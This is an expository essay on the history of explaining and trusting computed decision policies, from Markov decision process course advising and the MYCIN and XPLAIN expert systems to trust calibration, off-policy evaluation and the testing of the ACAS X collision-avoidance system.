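# Trust in and explanation of sequential decision policies before the explainable AI movement

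## What a policy is and why its advice is hard to follow

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation a decision-maker may be in. Policies are useful to doctors, repair technicians and student advisers because each choice they make changes which choices remain open later. A computer can often work out the policy that does best on average, but the result doesn't include reasons for the actions. From the 1970s until about 2016, before "explainable AI" became the name of a research field, researchers in several disciplines looked for ways to give people reasons to follow or reject such advice.

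### One student, three terms

A computer science undergraduate with three terms left chooses two electives each term. To graduate, she must pass six electives covering three subject areas. Some courses have prerequisites, and a weak grade now lowers the odds of a strong one later. To choose well this term, she has to consider later terms without knowing what grades she will get. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada modelled this problem, and *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) used the model to test a method of explanation.

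Their model is a Markov decision process (MDP), a framework that operations researchers formalised in the 1950s, according to *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Poupart, Khan and Black, 2010). *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Khan, 2013) formally defines an MDP's five components. A state is a full description of the situation at the moment of choice, which here means the student's grades so far, her grade average, the areas she has covered and the terms she has left. An action is something she can do in that state, such as registering for a particular pair of electives. A transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything in the student's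 past that still matters. A reward, R(s, a), is a number for how desirable it is to take action a in state s.

The last component is the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The course-advising model has no discounting, and both of its rewards arrive at the end of the third term, one for passing six electives and one for covering three areas. Khan and his co-authors also worked with a model that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. It runs for 100 steps with γ at 0.95, so a reward fourteen steps away counts for slightly less than half of an immediate one. They also interpret this γ as a 5% chance at each step that the process stops.

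The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward, discounted if the model says so, that the student can expect from that state onward if she follows a given policy. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total she can expect if she takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has at least as high a value in every state as any other policy. Its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

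V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the action value Q(s, a). It is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, plus γ times the average value of the next state, where each possible next state s′ is weighted by its probability. The value of s is the highest action value available there, and the optimal action is the one that gives it.

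In an invented example, the student has two terms left, takes two courses a term, and has already passed two electives. The only reward is 100 for having six passes at the end, so a single failure puts it out of reach. The calculation starts with the last term. If she enters it with four passes and a certain prerequisite, her best pair of courses gives her a 0.8 chance of passing both, so that state has a value of 80. Without the prerequisite, her best chance is 0.5 and the state's value is 50. In the term before, an easy pair that leaves out the prerequisite gives her a 0.95 chance of passing both courses, for an action value of 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. A harder pair that includes it gives her only a 0.7 chance, but its action value is 0.7 × 80 = 56. The optimal advice is therefore the harder pair, even though she is more likely to fail a course in it.

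A computer repeats this step for every state, working backward from the last term. If a problem has no fixed end, the computer can start from rough values and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. This is called value iteration.

### States made of variables

The invented case has a handful of states, while the Waterloo model has 117.4 million because each state combines the values of many variables. For each of four core courses and seven electives, a variable records Good, Pass, Fail or Not Taken. Those eleven variables alone allow about 4.2 million combinations. The remaining variables, such as the grade average and the number of terms left, bring the total to 117.4 million. The model has far fewer actions, since seven electives form 21 possible pairs.

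In a factored MDP, each state is a combination of values of named variables. The designer does not have to write down a probability for every pair of states, because each variable usually depends on only a few others. In the course-advising model, for example, a student's grade in a new course depends only on her grades in its prerequisites and her grade average.

The saving is in the description of the model and does not by itself shorten the policy. The full Waterloo policy is a table with 117.4 million rows, each containing one of 21 course pairs. At fifty rows to the page, it would fill more than two million pages. Nobody can check such a table by reading it, and a student who looks up her own row finds only two course codes. The variables do at least make it possible to describe very large sets of states in terms that a student and an adviser both understand, such as "six electives passed".

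### Where a policy comes from

People use the phrase "learned policy" loosely for the products of three different procedures. In one, specialists write down the transition probabilities and rewards, and a computer solves the resulting model. Nothing is learned from data, so "computed policy" would be a better name. Khan describes the usual practice as repeatedly adjusting the parameters until the output looks right, after which the experts still cannot verify that the policy reflects what they wanted.

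Designers can instead estimate the model from records and then solve it. The Waterloo model is largely of this type. Its transition probabilities come from several years of data on about 14,000 undergraduates, while its rewards follow the degree requirements and needed no estimation. A policy from such a model is learned from data, but indirectly, because optimisation computes it from the estimated model.

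The remaining procedure is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and observing what follows. Some of these programs estimate transition probabilities and rewards as they learn. Others store only action values, so there is no model to consult when someone asks why an action had the highest value.

Khan doubts that trial and error suits an advisory system. To learn this way, the program must sometimes recommend actions that may turn out to be poor, which is unacceptable in most domains. The program also depends on a person to carry out the action. A student who thinks a recommendation is bad will ignore it, so the program never observes what would have happened, even if the recommendation was right. She may also assume that the program has noted her refusal and will not repeat the suggestion, but nothing in standard reinforcement learning ensures this.

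### Why the advice is hard to follow

However a policy was produced, the person who receives its advice faces much the same difficulties. One is that the benefit of an action may come later. In the invented example, the only reason to take the harder pair of courses is a prerequisite that helps a term later. Khan and his co-authors note that people have no ready intuition for the probability of an event several steps ahead. The course-advising problem covers only three terms, while the handwashing model extends 100 steps ahead. Another difficulty is that the action value assumes the student will keep following the policy, a condition that is easy to miss. If she takes the harder pair now but makes her own choices in the last term, the figure of 56 no longer applies.

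Uncertainty makes the advice even harder to follow, because the outcome does not show whether the advice was good. The student who takes the harder pair has a 30% chance of failing at least one course, and if she does, she cannot tell from her own experience whether the recommendation was wrong or she was unlucky. She also cannot easily picture all the grades she might get. If each course can end in Good, Pass or Fail, two courses a term allow nine combinations of grades in one term and 729 over three terms, and the policy may respond differently to each.

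The numbers used to compare actions can also be hard to interpret. Poupart and his co-authors give an example in which each of the two degree requirements carries a reward of 100. The best action gives a 0.67 chance of completing six courses and a 0.95 chance of covering three areas, for a total of 162. The runner-up gives chances of 0.25 and 0.68, for a total of 93. The 69-point gap determines the choice, but the points have no real-world unit. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap to 690 without changing the advice. Rewards in money or time are easier to interpret, but most models have to put a number on preferences that have no natural scale.

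In this example the best action is ahead on both requirements, so their relative weight makes no difference. When one pair of courses is better for finishing six electives and another is better for covering the areas, the recommendation depends on how the designer weighted the two requirements. A student who sees only the total cannot tell that she might have weighted them differently.

The last obstacle is that the answer comes from an optimisation no person carries out. A human adviser can retrace how she arrived at a suggestion, and a program that applies explicit rules can at least list the rules it used. The corresponding record for an MDP would be a very long series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and few people would understand the advice better after reading it. A short explanation doesn't help either. Poupart and colleagues call "the action maximises expected utility"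 the most primitive explanation available, where expected utility means the probability-weighted total of the rewards. This is true of every optimal action in every MDP, so the student learns nothing specific about hers. The result may surprise even the designer, who finds out what the MDP recommends by solving it, whereas the people who wrote the rules of earlier systems mostly knew what those systems ought to recommend.

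Khan argues that people need to see which parts of the input, meaning which probabilities and rewards, led to a recommendation, rather than a record of the calculation. The mathematics of MDPs is well established, so there is little point in checking the arithmetic if the programmers have implemented it correctly. This argument is persuasive for models that a computer can solve exactly. Khan concedes that it is weaker for large problems, where designers use approximate methods and the expert has reason to ask whether the approximation produced a wrong answer.

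### The period and the people

The search for explanations is younger than the MDP. It started with the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, and its early form ended around 2016. That end date is a convention, but a good marker for it is the call for proposals *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), posted on 10 August 2016 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, date the programme's launch to May 2017. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) had already used the phrase and its abbreviation in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, for software that let simulated soldiers in an army training game answer questions about their behaviour.

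DARPA's new programme began with two areas of test problems, classifying events in multimedia data and building decision policies for a simulated autonomous system. DARPA's summary of earlier research cites five works from 1975 to 2004 and describes the early systems as logical and symbolic, able to produce a trace of their inferences. None of the five is about explaining an MDP policy, although Khan and others had been publishing on that problem for several years.

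The omission is understandable because the work was scattered across several fields. Medical informatics researchers built the first explanation facilities, for programs that advised doctors. Decision analysts, who study how to structure choices in terms of probabilities and preferences, tried to put comparisons of expected utility into ordinary language. Automated planning researchers came to the problem later, as MDPs became practical for larger tasks; the 2009 Waterloo paper appeared at their main conference.

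A series of workshops on "explanation-aware computing" gave some of these people a common venue. The series grew out of a 2005 symposium and continued in 2007 and 2008. Its aim, according to Roth-Berghofer, Schulz and colleagues (2008) in *Proceedings of the ECAI-08 Workshop on Explanation-aware Computing ExaCt2008*, was to make systems more dependable and increase users' acceptance and feeling of control. Francisco Elizalde and his co-authors presented an approach to explaining MDP advice there in 2007, and Khan and colleagues presented an early version of theirs in 2008. The workshops were small, drawing 16 submissions in 2009, according to Roth-Berghofer, Tintarev and Leake (2009) in *Proceedings of the IJCAI-09 workshop on Explanation-aware Computing (ExaCt 2009)*, and seven in 2012.

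## Why users had to trust a policy before it was put to use

An advisory program leaves the decision to a person, who is responsible for the result. A doctor who prescribes a drug cannot blame the software that suggested it, and a student who registers for a course has to accept the grade. Both can ignore the advice, in which case even a good policy has no effect. A record of good results might persuade them, but nobody can collect one until people start following the policy, so they need some other reason to start.

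Users can also trust a faulty policy, and following it may harm them. Researchers therefore had to persuade users to accept good advice while leaving them able to spot bad advice.

Poupart and colleagues asked how to ensure that users trust a policy and how to verify that the model and the policy computed from it are correct. A student needs a reason to register for the recommended courses, while the people who built the model need a way to find their mistakes. The same explanation may help both. A student may be convinced by a high chance of covering all three subject areas, and an adviser who reads the same explanation and knows that one of the courses no longer counts towards its area will see that the model is out of date.

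Khan treats an expert's rejection of an explanation as a sign of a fault in the model. He turns the expert's preferred action into a constraint on the probabilities and rewards, then searches for values that make that action optimal. This is useful only as far as the expert is right. One reason to compute a policy is that it may contain better actions than the experts would choose, and a designer who corrects the model after every disagreement will remove those actions along with the model's faults.

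The two purposes can also conflict. If the model is wrong, a reassuring explanation makes matters worse, because the user follows advice she would otherwise have questioned.

### What physicians asked for

Much of the early concern with trust came from medicine. Through the 1970s the Stanford developers of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, were convinced that doctors would not accept a program that could not explain itself. They concede in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that this was an intuition, which only a controlled study in a clinic could have proved. The next best option was to ask physicians what they wanted, which the developers did in 1980.

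Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report answers from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. Almost half of the 146 had no experience with computers. The questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation program might have to do, and the physicians rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). A positive score meant that they considered the capability important.

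| Rank of 15 | What the program should do | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| 2 | Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 7 | Simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| 13 | Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
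| 15 | Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation was the physicians' most important demand, and they agreed about it more closely than about any other on the list. Half of the attendees filled in the questionnaire again after the tutorial. Their demands had risen overall, from a mean of 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance stayed the same. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were very accurate.

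The answers do not fully support that conclusion. The two statements about accuracy were about whether a program must *never* be wrong, and a doctor could reject that requirement but still care more about accuracy than about explanation. No statement covered whether the program should be right as often as a specialist. Most of the physicians had also never used the kind of program they were describing, so their scores record what they said they wanted and give no evidence of what they would have done.

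The sample is also narrow, since nearly all the doctors had ties to a university. Teach and Shortliffe warn that they therefore cannot generalise with certainty to doctors across the country, yet they later say they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. The warning is better supported than the later claim. MYCIN, which could explain its reasoning, never came into routine use, partly because a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

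### Misuse, disuse and matched trust

Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators had found that people could trust a machine too much as well as too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse, and later researchers adopted the terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped.

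False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will sound falsely about 100 times for each real fault. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore the real fault too.

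*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

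Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator can trust a system without relying on it, for instance when she has no time to switch it on. Following work by Muir in 1987, they call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

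A user can have the right overall level of trust in a program and still rely on it in the wrong cases. If a program's recommendations are right 90% of the time and a student follows a random 90% of them, her reliance matches the program's accuracy, but she follows 90% of the bad recommendations and rejects 10% of the good ones. She lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system. Well-founded trust needs both, since it means relying heavily on the advice where it is right and little where it is wrong.

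This is, in principle, a strong argument for explanations. A success rate gives the student one number for all the program's advice, whereas an explanation concerns the recommendation in front of her. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations lead people to rely on the right recommendations, and researchers were slow to study how people's trust comes to match a system's capability. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) still described research on the psychology of that process as scarce.

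### How an optimal policy can be wrong

Even an optimal policy can be wrong, because it is optimal only within its model, and the model may describe the world poorly. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory faced several versions of this problem when they designed ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They computed its policy by solving a Markov decision process (MDP).

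The transition probabilities may be wrong. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) shows this with a simplified model in which every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. The optimal policy in that model gives no alert when a collision is less than five seconds away, because it would come too late. Some real pilots react faster, and for them the alert might have prevented the collision. The error comes entirely from the assumption about pilots. The full ACAS X model therefore allows for a wide range of delays. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer) likewise warns that a policy optimised for one fixed pilot response can become less safe when pilots behave differently.

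The reward may leave out something that people care about. A designer could tune a collision-avoidance system to put as much distance as possible between two aircraft, but a large manoeuvre adds to the work of pilots and air traffic controllers and might bring one of the aircraft close to a third. The Waterloo course-advising model has rewards for only two degree requirements, so its optimal policy doesn't account for how hard the courses are or whether they interest the student.

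Some states may also be too rare to appear in the data. Near mid-air collisions are so rare that Kochenderfer and colleagues could not estimate their frequency accurately from radar recordings alone, so the laboratory built a statistical model of US airspace to generate artificial encounters. In the Waterloo case, even if each of the 14,000 students had passed through ten states that no other student reached, the records would include only about 0.1% of the model's 117.4 million states. The designers filled in the rest by assuming that each grade depends on only a few variables. That assumption may be reasonable, but the records cannot confirm it for combinations of grades that no student has had.

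Explanations expose some of these faults better than others. An adviser who sees a 90% chance of passing a notoriously hard course can object at once. A missing reward is harder to notice because the explanation does not mention it. Errors about a very rare state may also be hard to notice, because the expert, like the model's designers, may have seen few examples of it.

### Whether good performance is enough

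People rely on many things that nobody has explained to them. Few passengers know how a lift works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. One could argue that a policy, too, can be judged by its test results alone, without an explanation.

How far this objection succeeds depends on how rare a failure has to be. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

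(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 students have followed the policy without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To claim with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, the testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 474,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of real use. A trial of the course-advising policy lasts three terms, and a curriculum change may make the earlier results irrelevant. Trials with real people also put them at risk from the policy before anyone has established that it is safe.

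Good performance is enough reason to trust a policy when failures do little harm or trials are easy to run. A busy website can test a policy for choosing advertisements on hundreds of thousands of visitors, and it loses very little from a bad choice. Running as many trials of a medical policy would be slow and possibly dangerous.

An expert who approves the reasons behind 20 of a policy's recommendations learns very little about how often the policy's other recommendations fail. But examining the reasons may let her find a mistaken probability on the first day, before it has harmed anyone, whereas a test reveals the mistake only after it has affected enough outcomes. Explanations and tests are therefore better used together.

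### Testing a policy on old records

Designers who cannot test a policy on people may still have records of earlier decisions, but those decisions followed some other policy, such as doctors' habits or students' choices. Estimating the value of a new policy from such records is called off-policy evaluation.

The standard method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have produced. For a sequence of H decisions, the weight of a record is

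w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ), for t = 1 to H

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy chooses the recorded action aₜ in the recorded state sₜ. The designer multiplies each record's total reward by its weight and averages the results. This average is correct in expectation if the old policy had some chance of taking each action that the new one would take.

The average becomes very noisy as H grows, because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always picks one of them. A record has a weight of 2 to the power H if all its actions match the new policy's, and zero otherwise. With three decisions, one record in eight matches, and its weight is 8. With 20 decisions, only about one in a million matches, and its weight is about a million. Most sets of records will then contain no match and give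 an estimate of zero, while a chance match will make the estimate far too large.

Even three decisions can be too many if there are enough actions. If each of the 14,000 Waterloo students had picked one of the 21 course pairs at random in each of three terms, there would be 9,261 equally likely sequences, and on average fewer than two students would have followed each. Real students choose less randomly, so more of them would match the policy's sequence if they often agree with it, and fewer if they don't.

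*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addressed the noise in estimates of a policy's value. Earlier methods gave an estimate without measuring its reliability. This paper's method instead calculates a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The designer can then choose to adopt the new policy only if the bound is higher than the current policy's value. The method caps large weighted totals so that a few enormous weights don't dominate the result. If rewards are never negative, the cap can only make the estimate more cautious. When too few records resemble the new policy, the bound is so low that the designer learns little and has no grounds to switch.

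The bound applies to the average result, so it does not guarantee a good result for a student in an unusual state. It is also calculated from the reward the designer chose, so it cannot show that the designer left something out. Later work reduced the noise in estimates for long sequences. Liu and colleagues (2018), for example, compare how often the two policies visit each state instead of multiplying a ratio for every step. Neither approach can make up for actions missing from the records. In 2026, as in 2015, off-policy evaluation is most informative when sequences are short, records are plentiful and people have already tried what the new policy recommends.

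### ACAS X and the route through testing

ACAS X is the clearest case of a computed policy whose designers relied mainly on tests. It is the intended successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry worldwide. TCAS applies complicated hand-written rules, and its safety depends on how pilots respond to its advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's advice to climb. The other pilot also descended, as TCAS had advised. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its advice in time.

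The designers of ACAS X replaced these rules with a table. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the MDP used to compute it may need as many as 10 million states, which describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft. Its actions are the possible advisories, including no alert. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, while issuing an advisory, reversing it or demanding a steeper climb carries a smaller one. An ordinary desktop computer solved the model in about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up the best action.

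A pilot with 20 seconds to avoid a collision has no time to read reasons. The engineers instead tested the policy on four kinds of encounter:

- recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert
- artificial encounters generated from the statistical model of US airspace
- simulations of particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, some with deliberate errors by pilots or controllers
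- unlikely encounters that are especially hard to resolve

Over six rounds, a team of experts reviewed the results, asked for changes and repeated the tests. Compared with TCAS, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts and reduced the risk of collision by 47%. Elsewhere the same article gives the safety improvement as 54%, which appears to be a slip. The risk ratios are 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, so about 54% of the TCAS risk remains. On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X did worse and issued 38% more advisories, because the designers had not included those approaches in the model they optimised.

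The simulations later grew much larger. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, refers to billions of simulated flight hours. That is far more than the 300,000 trials needed for a claim of 1 in 100,000, but the claim would hold for real flights only if the simulator is accurate. Flight tests help to check that. The first, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned for 2013, was meant to find out whether the system worked as it had in simulation and whether flight crews found the alerts acceptable. It could not measure a collision risk as small as 1 in 100,000.

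The engineers counted reversed advisories and unnecessary altitude crossings partly because these can confuse pilots or make them mistrust the system. They also wanted fewer needless alerts, since in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision. The Air Current reports that ACAS X reduces nuisance alerts by 65% and collision risk by 20%, and that studies have found pilots more likely to respond when there are fewer nuisance alerts. The 20% safety gain is smaller than the 47% from 2012, which is a reason not to treat the earlier figure as settled.

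The work also involved explaining the policy to experts. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the optimal action against relative altitude and time to collision for a simplified model. One plot had a notch where the policy delays an alert because the two aircraft are at nearly the same height. The notch surprised many people with years of experience on TCAS. The policy waits because a moment later it may be clearer which aircraft will end up higher, and the system can then avoid giving advice that it would have to reverse. Without this explanation, an expert could easily have mistaken the notch for a bug.

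The tests led to official approval of ACAS X. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that the version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, is approved for use in European airspace, but no operator has deployed it. In the United States, the requirement to use it applies only to entirely new aircraft types. A product manager at the equipment maker ACSS therefore expects airlines to adopt it between 2035 and 2040.

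A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, increased the pressure to move faster. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that existing ones be retrofitted with it. Victims' families objected that the technologies in one of the resulting bills were not ready for the market, CBS News reported in *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in November 2026 to require a different technology on civilian aircraft, ADS-B In, which shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. They had not yet settled the terms for military aircraft or passed the bill.

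## Rule traces and design knowledge in expert systems

A doctor choosing an antibiotic usually has time to question the advice she gets, unlike a pilot facing a collision. MYCIN's developers gave doctors two commands for doing this, WHY and HOW, and the program answered both by displaying the rules it was using. Within a few years, one of the developers explained why displaying the rules was not enough.

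### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN used rules that its developers had collected from medical experts. Each rule had conditions, a conclusion and a certainty factor, a number no greater than 1 that indicated how strongly the conclusion followed if the conditions definitely held. The program worked backward from its goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it found the rules that could identify one and tried to establish their conditions. If it could not yet settle a condition, it made that condition a new goal and either tried more rules or asked the doctor.

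In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037. Three of its conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

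The doctor types WHY again, this time to ask why MYCIN needs the category. MYCIN displays Rule 003, under which, because the blood sample came from a normally sterile site, any member of the category that has the same need for oxygen as the organism is a likely identity, with a certainty of 0.9. Each WHY moves one step up the chain, from the hospital question to the category and then to the identity.

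The HOW command moves down MYCIN's chain of reasoning. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the response cites Rule 027. That rule supported this conclusion with a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, growth only without oxygen, with a certainty of 0.2. If she asks about the gram stain, the response is that she supplied the result in answer to question 11.

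To answer questions about its reasoning, MYCIN kept a record of each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether they succeeded. It could print any rule in English because the developers built all the rules from about 60 components, each with its own English template, so nobody had to write an explanation for a new rule. A doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not reached some conclusion, and the program would find the rules that could have led to it and report what had stopped them.

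These explanations were accurate, since MYCIN printed the same rules it had applied. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) contrasts this approach with "canned text", messages that programmers write in advance and attach to parts of a program. Programmers have to foresee every question a user might ask, and they may forget to update the messages when they change the code.

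MYCIN's explanations were also piecemeal. In a sample exchange in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981), a doctor asks why the program decided to treat for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. She gets a list of three rule numbers, with the certainty rising from 0.29 to 0.64 to 0.82. To understand the decision, she has to display all three rules and put the argument together herself. MYCIN could combine several rules in one answer if users typed a number after WHY, but they seldom did.

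### What the rules left out

A doctor can read a complete trace and still have no reason to believe the rules in it. One MYCIN rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The program could display this rule and confirm that the patient was seven, but it could not explain that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, because the developers had not recorded that in the program. The reason matters most when the rule should be broken. If no other drug will save the child, a doctor may accept blackened teeth, but she cannot weigh that risk if she sees only the prohibition.

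The tetracycline rule comes from Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an analysis he first published in 1983. He had built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and was surprised by how little the existing explanations could help a student. He sorted the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy, and illustrated all three with Rule 543. This rule applies to a patient with bacterial meningitis who is taking corticosteroids. It concludes that *E. coli* may be the cause, with a certainty of 0.4, and gives weaker evidence for two other bacteria.

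Support is the reason the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the set of categories behind the rule. Steroid treatment is one of several conditions that lower a patient's defences, and all three bacteria are gram-negative rods. MYCIN's rules did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan for what to consider next. A specialist might ask about steroids because she has decided to look for unusual causes. MYCIN would ask about alcoholism before steroids only because its developers entered Rule 535 before Rule 543.

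The order of conditions within a rule often had a purpose that the program did not record. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The age condition adds nothing to the medical argument and only stops the program from asking about a child's drinking, but the two conditions look equally important in the printed rule.

According to Clancey, the certainty factor in a rule based on causes generally mixes how likely a disease is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A doctor who reads 0.4 next to *E. coli* therefore cannot tell whether the bacterium is fairly likely or merely dangerous to overlook.

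Adding the missing reasons raises the problem of where to stop, because each causal step has causes of its own. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to a pattern they already know. Most readers stop asking once they learn that the drug discolours teeth. A demonstration program applied this idea to MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It restated the evidence in each rule as a step in the usual course of an infection. For a rule that links alcoholism to one bacterium, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also lowers the patient's defences.

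The experts may never have had these reasons in mind. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. A satisfying reason may also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, though it still helps students remember the sign.

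Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, took a more modest view of what such explanations achieve. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called them design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right. They can still help a doctor decide whether to trust the advice, because she can compare the stated reasons with what she knows.

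### Deriving the program from its reasons

Clancey added reasons to existing rules, whereas William Swartout had a computer derive the program from the reasons. Swartout worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to prescribe because a toxic dose is not much larger than an effective one and patients differ widely in their sensitivity.

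In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud. Some wanted to know how it had calculated a figure, which a trace could show. Others wanted a justification, including one who asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Others were confused by the program's own questions and asked, for example, whether "stable" kidney function could mean function that was abnormal but not changing. Swartout did not formally analyze these sessions, so they show what kinds of questions users asked but not how common each kind was.

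The old advisor gave poor justifications. If a doctor typed "why?" when it asked for the level of calcium in the blood, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It did not mention that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. Its account of what it had done for a patient was also poor. It included bookkeeping steps, such as moving a condition from one list to another, but showed the important step, reducing the dose, only as a "factor of reduction" of 0.67.

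Swartout argued that the programmer had used the medical reasons while writing the code but left them out because the code ran correctly without them. He compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. His solution, described in full in *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), was an automatic programmer that writes the advice program and records how it did so. It draws on a domain model, which contains facts about causes and effects, and domain principles, which are general methods for acting on such facts.

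The question about potassium shows how the parts fit together. The automatic programmer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. For this goal it finds a domain principle that could apply to any drug. The principle consists of a pattern to look for in the domain model and a method to use wherever the pattern fits:

- **Pattern:** a finding in the patient can cause a dangerous change, and a higher level of the drug can cause the same change.
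- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise, keep the dose as it is.

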